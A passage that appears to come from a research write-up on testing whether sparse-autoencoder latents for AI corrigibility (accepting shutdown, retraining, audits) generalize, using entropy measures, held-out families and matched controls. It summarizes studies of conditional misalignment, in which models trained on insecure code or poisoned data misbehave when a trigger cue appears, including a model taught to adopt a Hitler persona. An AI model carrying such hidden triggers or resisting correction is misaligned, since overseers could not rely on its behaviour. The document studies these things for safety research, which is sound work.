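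The entropy of a latent's activation values measures how widely its activations spread when sorted by strength. It shows whether the latent fires at about the same strength each time or at many different strengths. A latent that fired at exactly the same strength in all eight families would have an activation-value entropy of 0 and an entropy over scenarios of 3 bits.

### Weaknesses and remedies

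#### The level of firing

Dividing the rates by their sum removes information about their overall size. A latent that fires on one prompt in a thousand in every family gets the same score as latent C, 3 bits. Lawson and colleagues note the same loss of information in their distributions over layers, so they also plot the totals before dividing.

The usual remedy is a rate floor, which sets any rate below a chosen level to zero. A floor of 5% would leave B with exactly one family and exclude the one-in-a-thousand latent. The floor has to suit the latents, as the failure of the 95th-percentile cut-off showed, and a strict one can exclude too much. The SAE-LAPE paper suggests that latents for English may be more finely divided than those for other languages, so some miss its 10% requirement. A strict floor could also exclude a weak but general corrigibility latent. The mean rate should therefore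 appear next to the effective number, whatever the floor.

A rate floor doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires. One latent that SAE-LAPE classed as Japanese had firing rates concentrated in Japanese, but some of its strongest activations were on parts of Bulgarian words. Computing the shares from average activations as well as firing rates would make such cases easier to notice.

#### The division into scenarios

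The entropy also depends on how the researcher divides the scenarios. A neuron that fires equally on Swedish and Danish and nowhere else has an effective number of two languages, or one if the researcher groups them as Scandinavian. In the corrigibility example, splitting shutdown requests into four families raises B from 1.9 families out of 8 to 4.8 out of 11, even though the latent is unchanged.

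The remedy is to compute the entropy with both broad and fine divisions and to see where the spread comes from. If the families form groups, and $P_g$ is group *g*'s share of the firing, the total splits exactly into two parts:

$$H = H_{\text{between groups}} + \sum_g P_g\, H_{\text{within } g}$$

For B with four shutdown families, 1.93 of the 2.26 bits come from within the shutdown group and only 0.34 from differences between groups, which is equivalent to 1.3 groups. A's firing stays close to even whether the researcher merges or splits families.

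But this can only reveal the effect of divisions that someone thought to try. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet and repeated the search for low-entropy, language-specific units. The overlap between the new units and those for the original script, measured as common units divided by all units in either set, was typically below 0.3. The new units had almost no overlap with the units for English.

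A latent that fires only on Hindi written in Devanagari will have low entropy whether the researcher calls the category "Hindi" or "Hindi in Devanagari". But the name "Hindi" suggests that the latent represents the language, when it may represent only the script. A latent that seems specific to shutdown requests could likewise depend on their format.

Averages over many latents can hide such differences, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that the same latents are behaving the same way. When Verma and colleagues shuffled word order, the average entropy barely changed, but in several languages that use the Latin alphabet, the search selected a somewhat different set of latents.

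#### Small samples

Entropy computed from a few firings is too low on average, which makes rare general latents look narrow. Suppose a latent is equally likely to fire in each of eight families but fires on only eight of 800 prompts. Those firings will almost never land one in each family, so the expected entropy is about 2.25 bits, equivalent to 4.7 families, although the true value is 8.

The Miller–Madow correction adds an estimate of the missing entropy:

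$$H_{\text{corrected}} = H + \frac{m-1}{2N\ln 2}$$

Here *N* is the number of firings and *m* is the number of families in which the latent fired at least once. For the rare latent, the correction raises the average to about 2.63 bits, or 6.2 families, so it removes only half of the bias. For A, which would fire on 440 of 800 prompts, the correction is only about 0.01 bits.

A permutation null requires no formula. The researcher shuffles the family labels among the prompts, recomputes the entropy and repeats this thousands of times. The results show what entropy to expect from a latent that fires equally often but independently of family. Prompts from the same template should receive the same label in each shuffle. For the rare latent, 2.25 bits would be an ordinary result, but all eight firings would fall in one family less than once in a million shuffles.

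Mendoza-Smith used a similar null when comparing a new kind of autoencoder with a standard one. He called a latent in the new autoencoder novel if its firings overlapped little with those of any standard latent. Because rare latents overlap little with anything, he also drew random sets of tokens for each latent, each with as many tokens as the latent fired on. In the smallest version of the new autoencoder, 85% of the latents counted as novel, compared with 97% of the random sets. Much of the apparent novelty could therefore come from rarity alone, although the latents still overlapped with standard ones more than chance would predict.

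A permutation test is better at detecting narrowness than at confirming breadth. With 100 prompts per family, chance would produce unevenness as large as A's about a third of the time, so the test would not reject the hypothesis that A fires independently of family. Nor would it reject that hypothesis for C, or for many latents that fire too rarely to judge.

### Other indices of spread

Ecologists measure how many habitats a species uses, and biologists measure how many tissues a gene is active in. Some of their measures also work for latents.

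Levins' niche breadth, from ecology, is 1/Σ*p*<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>. Like the effective number, it equals *m* for a latent that fires equally often in *m* families. Squaring the shares gives small ones less weight, so background firing affects the index less. B scores 1.3 on this index, compared with 1.9 on the effective number. In the test with 40 families, it scores 3.4 compared with 10.9.

Biologists use the index tau to measure how specific a gene's activity is to one tissue. It compares each rate with the highest one:

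$$\tau = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \left(1 - \frac{r_k}{r_{\max}}\right)$$

*K* is the number of families. Tau is 0 for equal rates and 1 for a latent that fires in only one family. B's tau is 0.98 whether the test has eight families or 40. The drawback is that tau measures every rate relative to the highest one, which may come from a family with few prompts.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the family helps to predict whether the latent fires. With equally weighted families, it is

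$$I = h(\bar r) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(r_k), \qquad h(r) = -r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the equal-weight mean. The table compares these measures for the latents in the worked example. It includes a simple count of families above a threshold.

| Measure | A, D and E | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 2.99 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| Effective number of families | 8.0 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
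| Levins' niche breadth | 7.9 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Tau | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.007 | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Families with a rate above 10% | 8 | 1 | 8 |

All the measures give the same ranking, but in practice they differ in how they handle background firing and noise. The count is the easiest to explain, but it depends heavily on the threshold, as Lawson and colleagues found when they counted layers. Raising the threshold from 10% to 55% would reduce A's count from eight to four.

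Levins' index seems the best measure to report alongside the effective number, because a large gap between the two suggests that weak background firing accounts for much of the spread. Mutual information is harder to use as a measure of breadth. A latent that fires on 1% of shutdown prompts and never anywhere else is perfectly specific, but its mutual information is only 0.004 bits, lower than A's. A low value can therefore mean either that a latent fires evenly or that it hardly fires at all, and the mean rate is needed to tell these cases apart.

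## Whether firing carries over to scenarios not used to pick the latent

A researcher who scores a latent on the same prompts used to find it will usually overestimate its breadth, because a search through tens of thousands of latents will find some that fit any given set of prompts by chance. To check how much of the apparent breadth carries over, the researcher can test the latent on held-out prompt families that were not used to choose or label it.

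### Selection bias

Take a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the size that Jiang and colleagues used with Llama 3.3 70B. Say that a latent passes a family if it fires more often on the family's prompts than on ordinary requests. A latent that has nothing to do with correction would pass about half the time by chance. If its results in different families are independent, the expected number of such latents that pass all eight families is

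$$65{,}536 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = 256.$$

If the dictionary also contains one general latent for correction, it is one of 257 latents with a perfect record. Testing on four new families would cut the 256 accidental latents to about 16, and testing on eight would cut them to about one. The number of accidental latents grows with the size of the dictionary, so a search through a million latents would start with about 4,000 of them.

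A stricter pass mark greatly reduces the number of latents expected to pass all eight families by chance. If unrelated latents passed each family only 10% of the time, that number would be 0.0007. The true chance rate is hard to guess, but a researcher can estimate it by running the same search on eight families with nothing in common, such as recipes, tax questions and football reports, and counting the latents that pass all eight.

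Testing on held-out families removes only the latents that passed by chance. If people tend to correct models in formal language, a latent for formal language will also pass the test on every new family, and only matched controls can show that it responds to formality rather than correction.

### Choosing on some families and testing on others

With twelve families, the researcher could use eight to pick a latent and the other four to test it. Before looking at those four, the researcher fixes the latent, its threshold, the rule that turns token activations into a score for the whole text, and the pass mark. If the researcher changes any of these afterwards, the four test families have also been used for selection.

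Rotating which families are held out makes better use of them. In three rounds, each with a different four held out, every family serves as a test once. The search must restart from the whole dictionary in each round. Finding the same latent every time is some evidence that it is general. If each round finds a different latent, the average result describes the search procedure rather than any single latent. Keeping a few families out of every round gives the cleanest final test.

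The test has to hold out whole families of prompts, because new prompts from a family used to pick the latent can share its incidental features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give an example from a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) The latent fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. It would also have distinguished new texts from the same dataset, but might have failed on texts from another source.

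The researcher should report the firing rate in the worst held-out family alongside the mean. Latent A from the worked example fires on 50% to 60% of prompts in each of the eight families, with a mean of 55%. A latent that fires on 63% of prompts in seven families and never in the eighth has the same mean.

The lowest measured rate among the families is also low partly by chance. If a latent's true rate is 55% in all eight families and each family has 100 independent prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 48% on average. If shared templates reduce each family's 100 prompts to the equivalent of 9.5 independent prompts, as in the earlier calculation, it will be about 32%. When one family has a low rate, more templates should therefore be written for it before concluding that the latent is narrow.

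### How much a run of passes supports

For a claim about correction in general, each family counts as one piece of evidence, however many prompts it contains.

Suppose the researcher draws *n* held-out families at random from some larger population and the latent passes all of them. If a share *p* of the population would pass, the probability of that result is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The lowest share still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

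$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Held-out families passed | Share of the population that would pass, at least |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 7 of 8 | 53% |
| 8 of 8 | 69% |
| 16 of 16 | 83% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Eight passes out of eight are thus compatible with a latent that fails in almost a third of families. Supporting a pass rate of at least 95% takes 59 straight passes, or 92 passes out of 93 if the latent fails once. Families used to pick the latent don't count towards these totals.

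Testing several latents weakens the result further. If a researcher tests ten latents on the held-out families and reports one that passed all eight, a simple correction lowers the bound from 69% to 52%.

#### What "random" could mean

The bound assumes that scenario families are drawn at random, but nobody has a list of all the ways to oversee a model to draw from. One substitute is a log of real conversations in which people corrected models. A sample from the log would include families in proportion to how often they occur, so it would contain many corrected instructions and very few announcements of retraining, although retraining matters more for corrigibility.

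Another option is a grid of kinds of intervention (such as stopping, retraining or auditing), the people who might order one, the channels they might use and the settings the model works in. Six interventions, four kinds of person, three channels and five settings make 360 combinations, from which a computer can draw 59. Settings belong in the grid because behaviour can depend on them, as Qwen's uneven compliance in the ShutdownMod test suggests.

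The random draw justifies the 95% figure for the grid, even if neighbouring combinations are much alike, but it supports no conclusion about situations outside the grid. The researcher could widen the grid by asking several people to propose entries without telling them which latent is under test or what the training data contained.

Even a perfect sample shows only the share of families in which a latent fires. A latent that fires in 95% of them might not fire in the one where an uncorrected model would do the most damage.

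### New wording, new domain, new kind of oversight

Some held-out families are much harder tests than others. Suppose a researcher chose a latent using prompts in which someone tells a coding assistant to shut down, accept retraining or open its logs. The table gives held-out prompts at three levels of similarity to those prompts.

| Distance | Example | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
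| New wording | The operator tells the coding assistant to "wind up for good" | Dependence on particular phrases |
| New domain | A hospital manager shuts down a scheduling assistant | Dependence on programming vocabulary |
| New kind of oversight | A developer takes away the coding assistant's permission to send email | A separate trigger for each kind of intervention |

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains in geometric terms why distance matters. In a simple autoencoder, a latent fires on every activation vector on one side of a flat boundary. It separates a concept if it fires on all the available examples of the concept and on no other available inputs. It approximates the concept if its firing region also matches the concept in the rest of the space. A latent can separate a concept even if its firing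 region extends far into areas where nobody has tested an input. Two latents can therefore fire on exactly the same prompts in the selection families but on different prompts about hospital audits.

#### Texts like a latent's own examples

The easiest test is whether a latent fires on new texts that closely resemble the ones it already fires on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the share of such texts on which it fires. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which the latent fired and asked for ten new texts like them. They left the latent's label out of the prompt so that a poor label could not cause a low score.

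Firing carried over well to new texts for most latents, but not for some with clear meanings. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 62 texts on which a latent did not fire. They rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of texts on which the latent did fire.

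Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of autoencoder. One known cause of missed firings is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of the general one. Larger dictionaries therefore have less reliable latents, as well as more latents that could be picked by accident.

High sensitivity doesn't show that a latent fires broadly. Latent B would score close to 1, because any text that resembles its examples would contain the words "shut down". Sensitivity is more useful as a baseline for firing rates in other scenarios. A latent that fires on 50% of new shutdown prompts and 45% of handover prompts has carried over well to handovers, even though it would miss a pass mark of 50%.

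The method may not suit a corrigibility latent. Tian and colleagues cut the passages to roughly 20 tokens and tested only latents that still fired on at least 90% of their examples. They also required each latent to fire often enough to supply 15 examples. Together, these requirements excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. A latent that responds to who is giving an order and what the model was doing at the time may need a longer context.

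#### Moving to a new domain

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether latents for one abstract property carry over between domains. The property was answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. Like corrigibility, it can take very different forms. They used five datasets:

- SQuAD has passages followed by questions that the passage may or may not answer.
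- IDK has questions in the same style from another source.
- BoolQ has yes/no questions about a passage.
- A set of equations asks for a result such as *n*/*v* when the prompt gives both values, or *n* × *t* when it leaves *t* undefined.
- A set of questions about people asks, for example, the age of the actor Gerard Butler or of an invented person called Tania Scott.

The researchers searched about 131,000 latents at each of two layers of Gemma 2, using 2,000 SQuAD examples, and fitted a simple classifier to each of the best latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes, classifiers that use the whole activation vector. At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on new SQuAD questions and the probes about 90%.

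Rewording the instructions in five ways had little effect on the latents or the probe, but changing the dataset had a large one. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the questions about people, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Linear probes trained on different samples of SQuAD also varied widely in how well they carried over, so probes weren't a dependable alternative.

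Heindrich and colleagues found a latent with over 80% accuracy for every dataset when they searched on each one separately. At layer 20, the latents that worked for BoolQ, the equations and the questions about people differed from those the SQuAD search had found. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single latent.

For corrigibility, the equivalent would be one good latent for shutdown, another for retraining and a third for audits. The trigger hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a dictionary can also produce it by dividing a single general concept among several latents. Searching on several scenario families at once would be worthwhile, since a search on one family may miss a latent that is slightly worse there but much better elsewhere.

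The study's main results use each latent's value before the autoencoder sets low values to zero, so they measure a graded signal. With the final values, fewer latents were useful, but the overall pattern was the same.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a clearer failure in a much simpler concept. They trained classifiers on the latents of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on eight datasets altered in ways such as translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The classifiers often carried over less well than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations.

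One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers gave it the phrase in 15 other languages, it was most active on the English and did not fire on the French. The Golden Gate Bridge latent does carry over to other languages, so one latent's success in a new language is weak evidence that another will succeed.

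To test whether irrelevant latents had caused the classifiers to fail, they also asked OpenAI's o1 to rank a classifier's eight latents by relevance, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. The classifiers had lost much more than that under the shift, so the relevant latents were themselves too narrow.

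Neither study involved oversight, so how far a latent carries over from one kind of oversight to another remains untested.

### Labels and searches by AI agents

A latent's label is a guess about when it fires, based on the text used to write the label. To label a latent, Jiang and colleagues gave a language model ten phrases on which it fired and ten on which it didn't, and asked how the two sets differed. If the ten phrases on which it fired all came from shutdown requests, even a latent that fires on correction in general could be labeled "shutdown requests".

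Indirect evidence suggests that labels work best on text resembling the examples used to write them. Jiang and colleagues used labels to search six collections for documents with a given property, such as a particular tone. After they relabelled the latents with examples from two large datasets, the search improved on collections that resembled those datasets.

Labels can also be too broad or too narrow. The label "mentions of living rooms" was too broad for the latent that didn't fire on the French for "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues describe another latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A direct test would be to write the label from the selection families, then have a second model use it to predict firing in the held-out families.

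AI agents can increasingly search for latents, and they face the same selection problem. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings, among 131,072 latents in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, an agent wrote its own test texts, saw which latents fired and submitted one latent. The benchmark scored that latent on texts the agent had never seen, including controls that resembled the concept. On average, agents wrote between 33 and 115 different texts per search.

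The best agent's latents separated the concept from the controls with an average AUC of about 0.96, compared with 0.99 for latents chosen by experts. But some latents that had looked promising on the agents' own texts failed badly on others. For Portuguese, the latents that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna chose did not fire on a held-out Portuguese sentence about rain but fired on an English warranty statement. Gemini 3.8 Flash's choice missed several of the eight held-out Portuguese texts.

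Claude Opus 5 made one bad choice despite having held-out evidence against it. The agent tested its chosen latent on a Portuguese sentence and the English translation. The latent was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81), but the agent submitted it anyway. On another task, the same agent used cue-only controls such as "catalytic converter" to reject a latent that responded to the letters "cat".

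The benchmark also shows why researchers should fix the scoring rule in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent for Portuguese had an AUC of 1.000 when the score for a text was the average of its three strongest activations. Using only the single strongest activation lowered the AUC to 0.969, because one Portuguese loanword was enough to give an English text a high score. A researcher who compared both rules on the test texts and reported the better one would be using those texts for selection.

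### Families that resemble the training data

A nearby family of scenarios can be a harder test than a distant one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found examples of this while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Remedies that developers have proposed, including mixing in harmless data, worked on standard test questions, but misbehaviour often returned when the questions resembled the training data.

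In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip". When the trip in the prompt was a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. A system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task, raised the rate to 25.0%. With 20% insecure code, the rate under the same prompt was still 22.3%.

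The cue could be wording more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. During training they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to make the behaviour seem specific to that request. With the formatting instruction but no system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training prompt they nearly always did, and they often did even when a system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

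These experiments measured only behaviour, but a corrigibility latent could have the same kind of gap. Suppose a developer trains a model for corrigibility and also on recordings of coding agents that keep working when a message asks them to wait. The latent might then fire on corrections in hospitals, schools and shops but not on the same corrections in a terminal window, so testing it only on distant families would make it look general.

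The held-out set therefore needs both distant families and families that resemble training. Distant families can reveal a latent that fires only near the situations it was trained on. Families that share a format, topic or system prompt with some part of the training data can reveal a local exception. The training data here includes everything the model learned from, not only the corrigibility examples, so this set is hard to build for anyone outside the company that trained the model.

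The exceptions may also change between training runs. In the Hitler experiment, some models trained identically except for the random seed never gave that name under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", while others gave it up to 90% of the time. A held-out result for one model may therefore not apply to another trained the same way.

Families that resemble training need to be reported separately, because random sampling can easily miss them. If they make up 2% of the grid, a random draw of 59 families will contain none of them about 30% of the time. Even when the draw includes one, a failure there will barely lower the mean. For example, a latent that fires on 60% of prompts in 18 distant families and on none in two that resemble training still has a mean rate of 54%.

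## Matched controls for wording, topic and agreement

A latent for formal language, or for something else that corrections tend to share, could pass the test on every held-out family. People who correct a model often state their role, write in the imperative, use words such as "system" and "log", and get a polite "Understood" in reply. Detecting such latents requires matched controls, which are prompts that match the test prompts in everything except the property under study.

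### Cue-free rewrites and cue-only controls

A cue is a word, phrase or format that tends to accompany a situation without defining it. "Shut down" is a cue for shutdown requests, because people can order a model to stop without using the phrase, and can use the phrase about other things. A cue-free rewrite keeps the situation but removes its usual cues, while a cue-only control uses those cues in text where the situation is absent. The table gives an example of each for a shutdown request.

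| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "This is the operations lead. Please shut down now and leave the report unfinished." |
| Cue-free rewrite | "This is the operations lead. Please leave the report as it is. You won't run again after this message." |
| Cue-only control | "This is the operations lead. Please add to the report that the mail server will shut down at ten tonight, as scheduled." |

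The original, the cue-only control and the cue-free rewrite all have the same speaker, the same "please" and the same report. A latent for the phrase "shut down" would fire on the original and the control, while a latent for correction would fire on the original and the rewrite.

The rewrite also has to avoid near-synonyms such as "terminate" and "power off", or a latent that responds only to several specific words could pass the test. A list of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly is the best guide to what to remove. Someone who doesn't know which latent is under test should then check that the rewrite still contains an order and that the control doesn't. As with held-out families, the researcher should fix the latent and its threshold before anyone writes the controls.

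Let $r_{\text{free}}$ be the share of cue-free rewrites on which the latent fires and $r_{\text{only}}$ the share of cue-only controls on which it fires. Cue-free recall is $r_{\text{free}}$, and cue-only rejection is $1 - r_{\text{only}}$. Their mean is

$$\frac{r_{\text{free}} + (1 - r_{\text{only}})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r_{\text{free}} - r_{\text{only}}}{2}$$

A latent that always fires or never fires scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the latent fires more often on the cues than on the situation.

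### The five latents under both controls

In the worked example, firing rates alone could not distinguish latents A (correction in general), D (agreement) and E (several unrelated cues). The next table gives invented rates for all five latents on the controls. B's rates come only from shutdown requests, because no other family contains its trigger.

| Latent | Cue-free rate | Cue-only rate | Mean of recall and rejection |
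|---|---|---|---|
| A (general) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.725 |
| B (one trigger) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C (always on) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| D (agreement) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E (several triggers) | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Only A passes both halves of the test. Its firing rate falls only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.50, when the cues are removed, and it rarely fires when only the cues remain. B and E fail both halves. C and D keep firing on the cue-free rewrites, but they fire just as often on the cue-only controls. D does so because the model also agrees to the requests in the controls, such as adding a line about the mail server.

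The mean alone would be a poor criterion for passing a latent. A latent that fired on every cue-free rewrite and on 45% of the cue-only controls, which contain no correction, would score 0.775, higher than A. A weak latent that fired on 10% of the rewrites and none of the controls would score only 0.55. The researcher should therefore report both rates alongside the mean.

Because each rewrite and its control come from the same original, the researcher can also compare them pair by pair. Suppose there are 100 originals, and each latent fires on the rewrite independently of whether it fires on the control. Latent A would then fire on only the rewrite in about 47 pairs and on only the control in two or three. Latent D would fire on only the rewrite in about 25 pairs and on only the control in about 25.

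### Topic, length, politeness and agreement

Removing verbal cues alone would not have exposed D, and other latents could pass both halves for similar reasons. Each property that corrections tend to share needs its own control.

| Property | Control | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | A student asks how engineers shut down an AI system safely | A latent for AI oversight as a subject |
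| Length | The same order in a 15-word message and a 150-word one | A latent that fires near the start of a text |
| Politeness | A blunt order to shut down and a polite request for a recipe | A latent for courtesy |
| Obedience | The operations lead asks for another chart in the report | A latent for carrying out instructions |
| Agreement | A user remarks that the report reads well, and the model agrees | A latent for saying yes |

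Obedience and agreement need the most care, because accepting a correction involves both. When the operations lead asks for another chart, the model does as it is told, but nobody is trying to stop it, change it or check it. A good design varies two things separately: whether the prompt contains a correction and whether the model goes along with the request. Three kinds of latent that look the same on ordinary shutdown prompts would then fire in different places:

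| Situation | Latent for noticing a correction | Latent for accepting a correction | Latent for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, model complies | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Correction, model resists | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Ordinary request, model complies | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Ordinary request, model declines | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Latent A fires on the correction itself, so it may belong in the column for noticing. A model could notice every correction and still resist it. Separating noticing from accepting requires examples of resistance, which are rare in a model trained for corrigibility. The researcher could write resisting replies by hand, but the activations would then come from a model reading text it did not generate.

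Conflicts between two people offer another control for agreement. Suppose the operator orders the model to stop while a user begs it to finish. The model has to go against one of them, so there is no clear reason to expect a general agreement latent to fire more when the model sides with the operator, but a latent for obeying whoever has more authority would.

Research on steering shows how easily corrigibility and agreement could be mixed up. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built such vectors for five behaviours, including corrigibility. They paired each of 50 multiple-choice questions with the corrigible answer and with the opposite one, and found 122 latents in Llama 3 8B Instruct that were more active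 on the corrigible answers. GPT-4o-mini classified 14 of these latents as relevant to corrigibility and 108 as irrelevant, based on their labels. The researchers then added six latents that had not fired on the training examples but had labels similar to those of the relevant ones.

This method can't reliably separate corrigibility from agreement. A judge that sees only labels might well accept a latent labelled "expressions of agreement" as relevant, and the question pairs would not rule it out if the corrigible answer is usually the agreeable one.

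The change in behaviour is also inconclusive, because a push towards agreement could produce a gain of the size reported. On 50 open-ended questions, steering with the refined vector raised the share of corrigible answers from 88% to 98%, a gain of five answers. The 98% was the highest share across a grid of 25 settings for the vector's strength, and the lowest was 86%.

### Reasoning latents that respond to wording

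A much larger test of wording concerns reasoning instead of correction. Researchers often identify "reasoning latents" by looking for latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined what such latents respond to. They required a genuine reasoning latent to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, to stay silent on non-reasoning text that contains phrases such as "therefore", and to keep firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the reasoning.

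They sampled 1,000 texts each from a set of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, a set of general questions with written-out reasoning, and a large collection of web text, and cut them to 64 tokens. For each latent, they recorded the highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

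They kept the 100 latents with the highest *d* in each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). In the 14 main configurations, which used two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the average *d* of these latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally a medium to large effect.

#### Injecting tokens

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which each latent was most active and inserted a few, typically three, into 500 texts that contained no reasoning. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, and inserting whole phrases. They classified each latent by the method that raised its activation the most.

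| Class | *d* between injected and untouched texts | Share of latents in the main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10–55% |

The three token-driven classes together covered 45–90% of the latents in each main configuration. Eight more configurations, which added three models and two other ways of ranking the latents, widened the range to 43–96%.

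These totals include some small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen injected text would score higher than an untouched one 56% of the time for a *d* of 0.2, and 71% of the time for a *d* of 0.8. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of the latents showed some effect, but only 1% to 8% were in the strongest class. Taking the best of eight attempts also makes an effect easier to find, though with 500 texts in each group, chance would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2. Inserting random tokens in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the text.

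In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, injecting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning.

The contrastive method also chose largely different latents for the two reasoning datasets. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists of 100 shared between 11 and 32 latents. A latent that responds to reasoning in general should usually have appeared on both lists.

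#### Searching for counterexamples

Some context-dependent latents might still have been responding to reasoning. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini received the tokens and texts that activated a latent most strongly and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds.

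None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations or the 117 from the three additional models qualified as a reasoning latent. One latent fired on "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", from an arithmetic problem about Jane's stickers, and on a text that began "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply". It did not fire on a paraphrase that contained the same subtraction but was not in the first person. According to Gemini's analysis, the latent detected first-person accounts with words such as "first" and "effectively".

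Other counterexamples are less convincing. One paraphrase for the same latent replaced a passage about how to approach a question with a plain statement about trends in technology, which removed the deliberation along with the wording. For another latent, a text about how hikers should cross a mountain pass counted as free of reasoning, although it describes a plan. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict. No latent passed in any configuration, so it is unclear whether the procedure would recognise a sound one. Three counterexamples of each kind show that a latent makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

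Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They treat steering results as weak evidence either way, because amplifying a latent for the word "wait" could change how a model writes without involving anything that represents reasoning.

Someone studying a corrigibility latent could adapt both methods. They could use token injection and the search for counterexamples to help find the latent's cues, then write a separate set of rewrites and controls, with those cues in mind, to measure its error rates.

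### Why sparsity can favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect latents for cues. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in many reasoning texts, such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* represents everything else about the reasoning and varies randomly from text to text, spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1.

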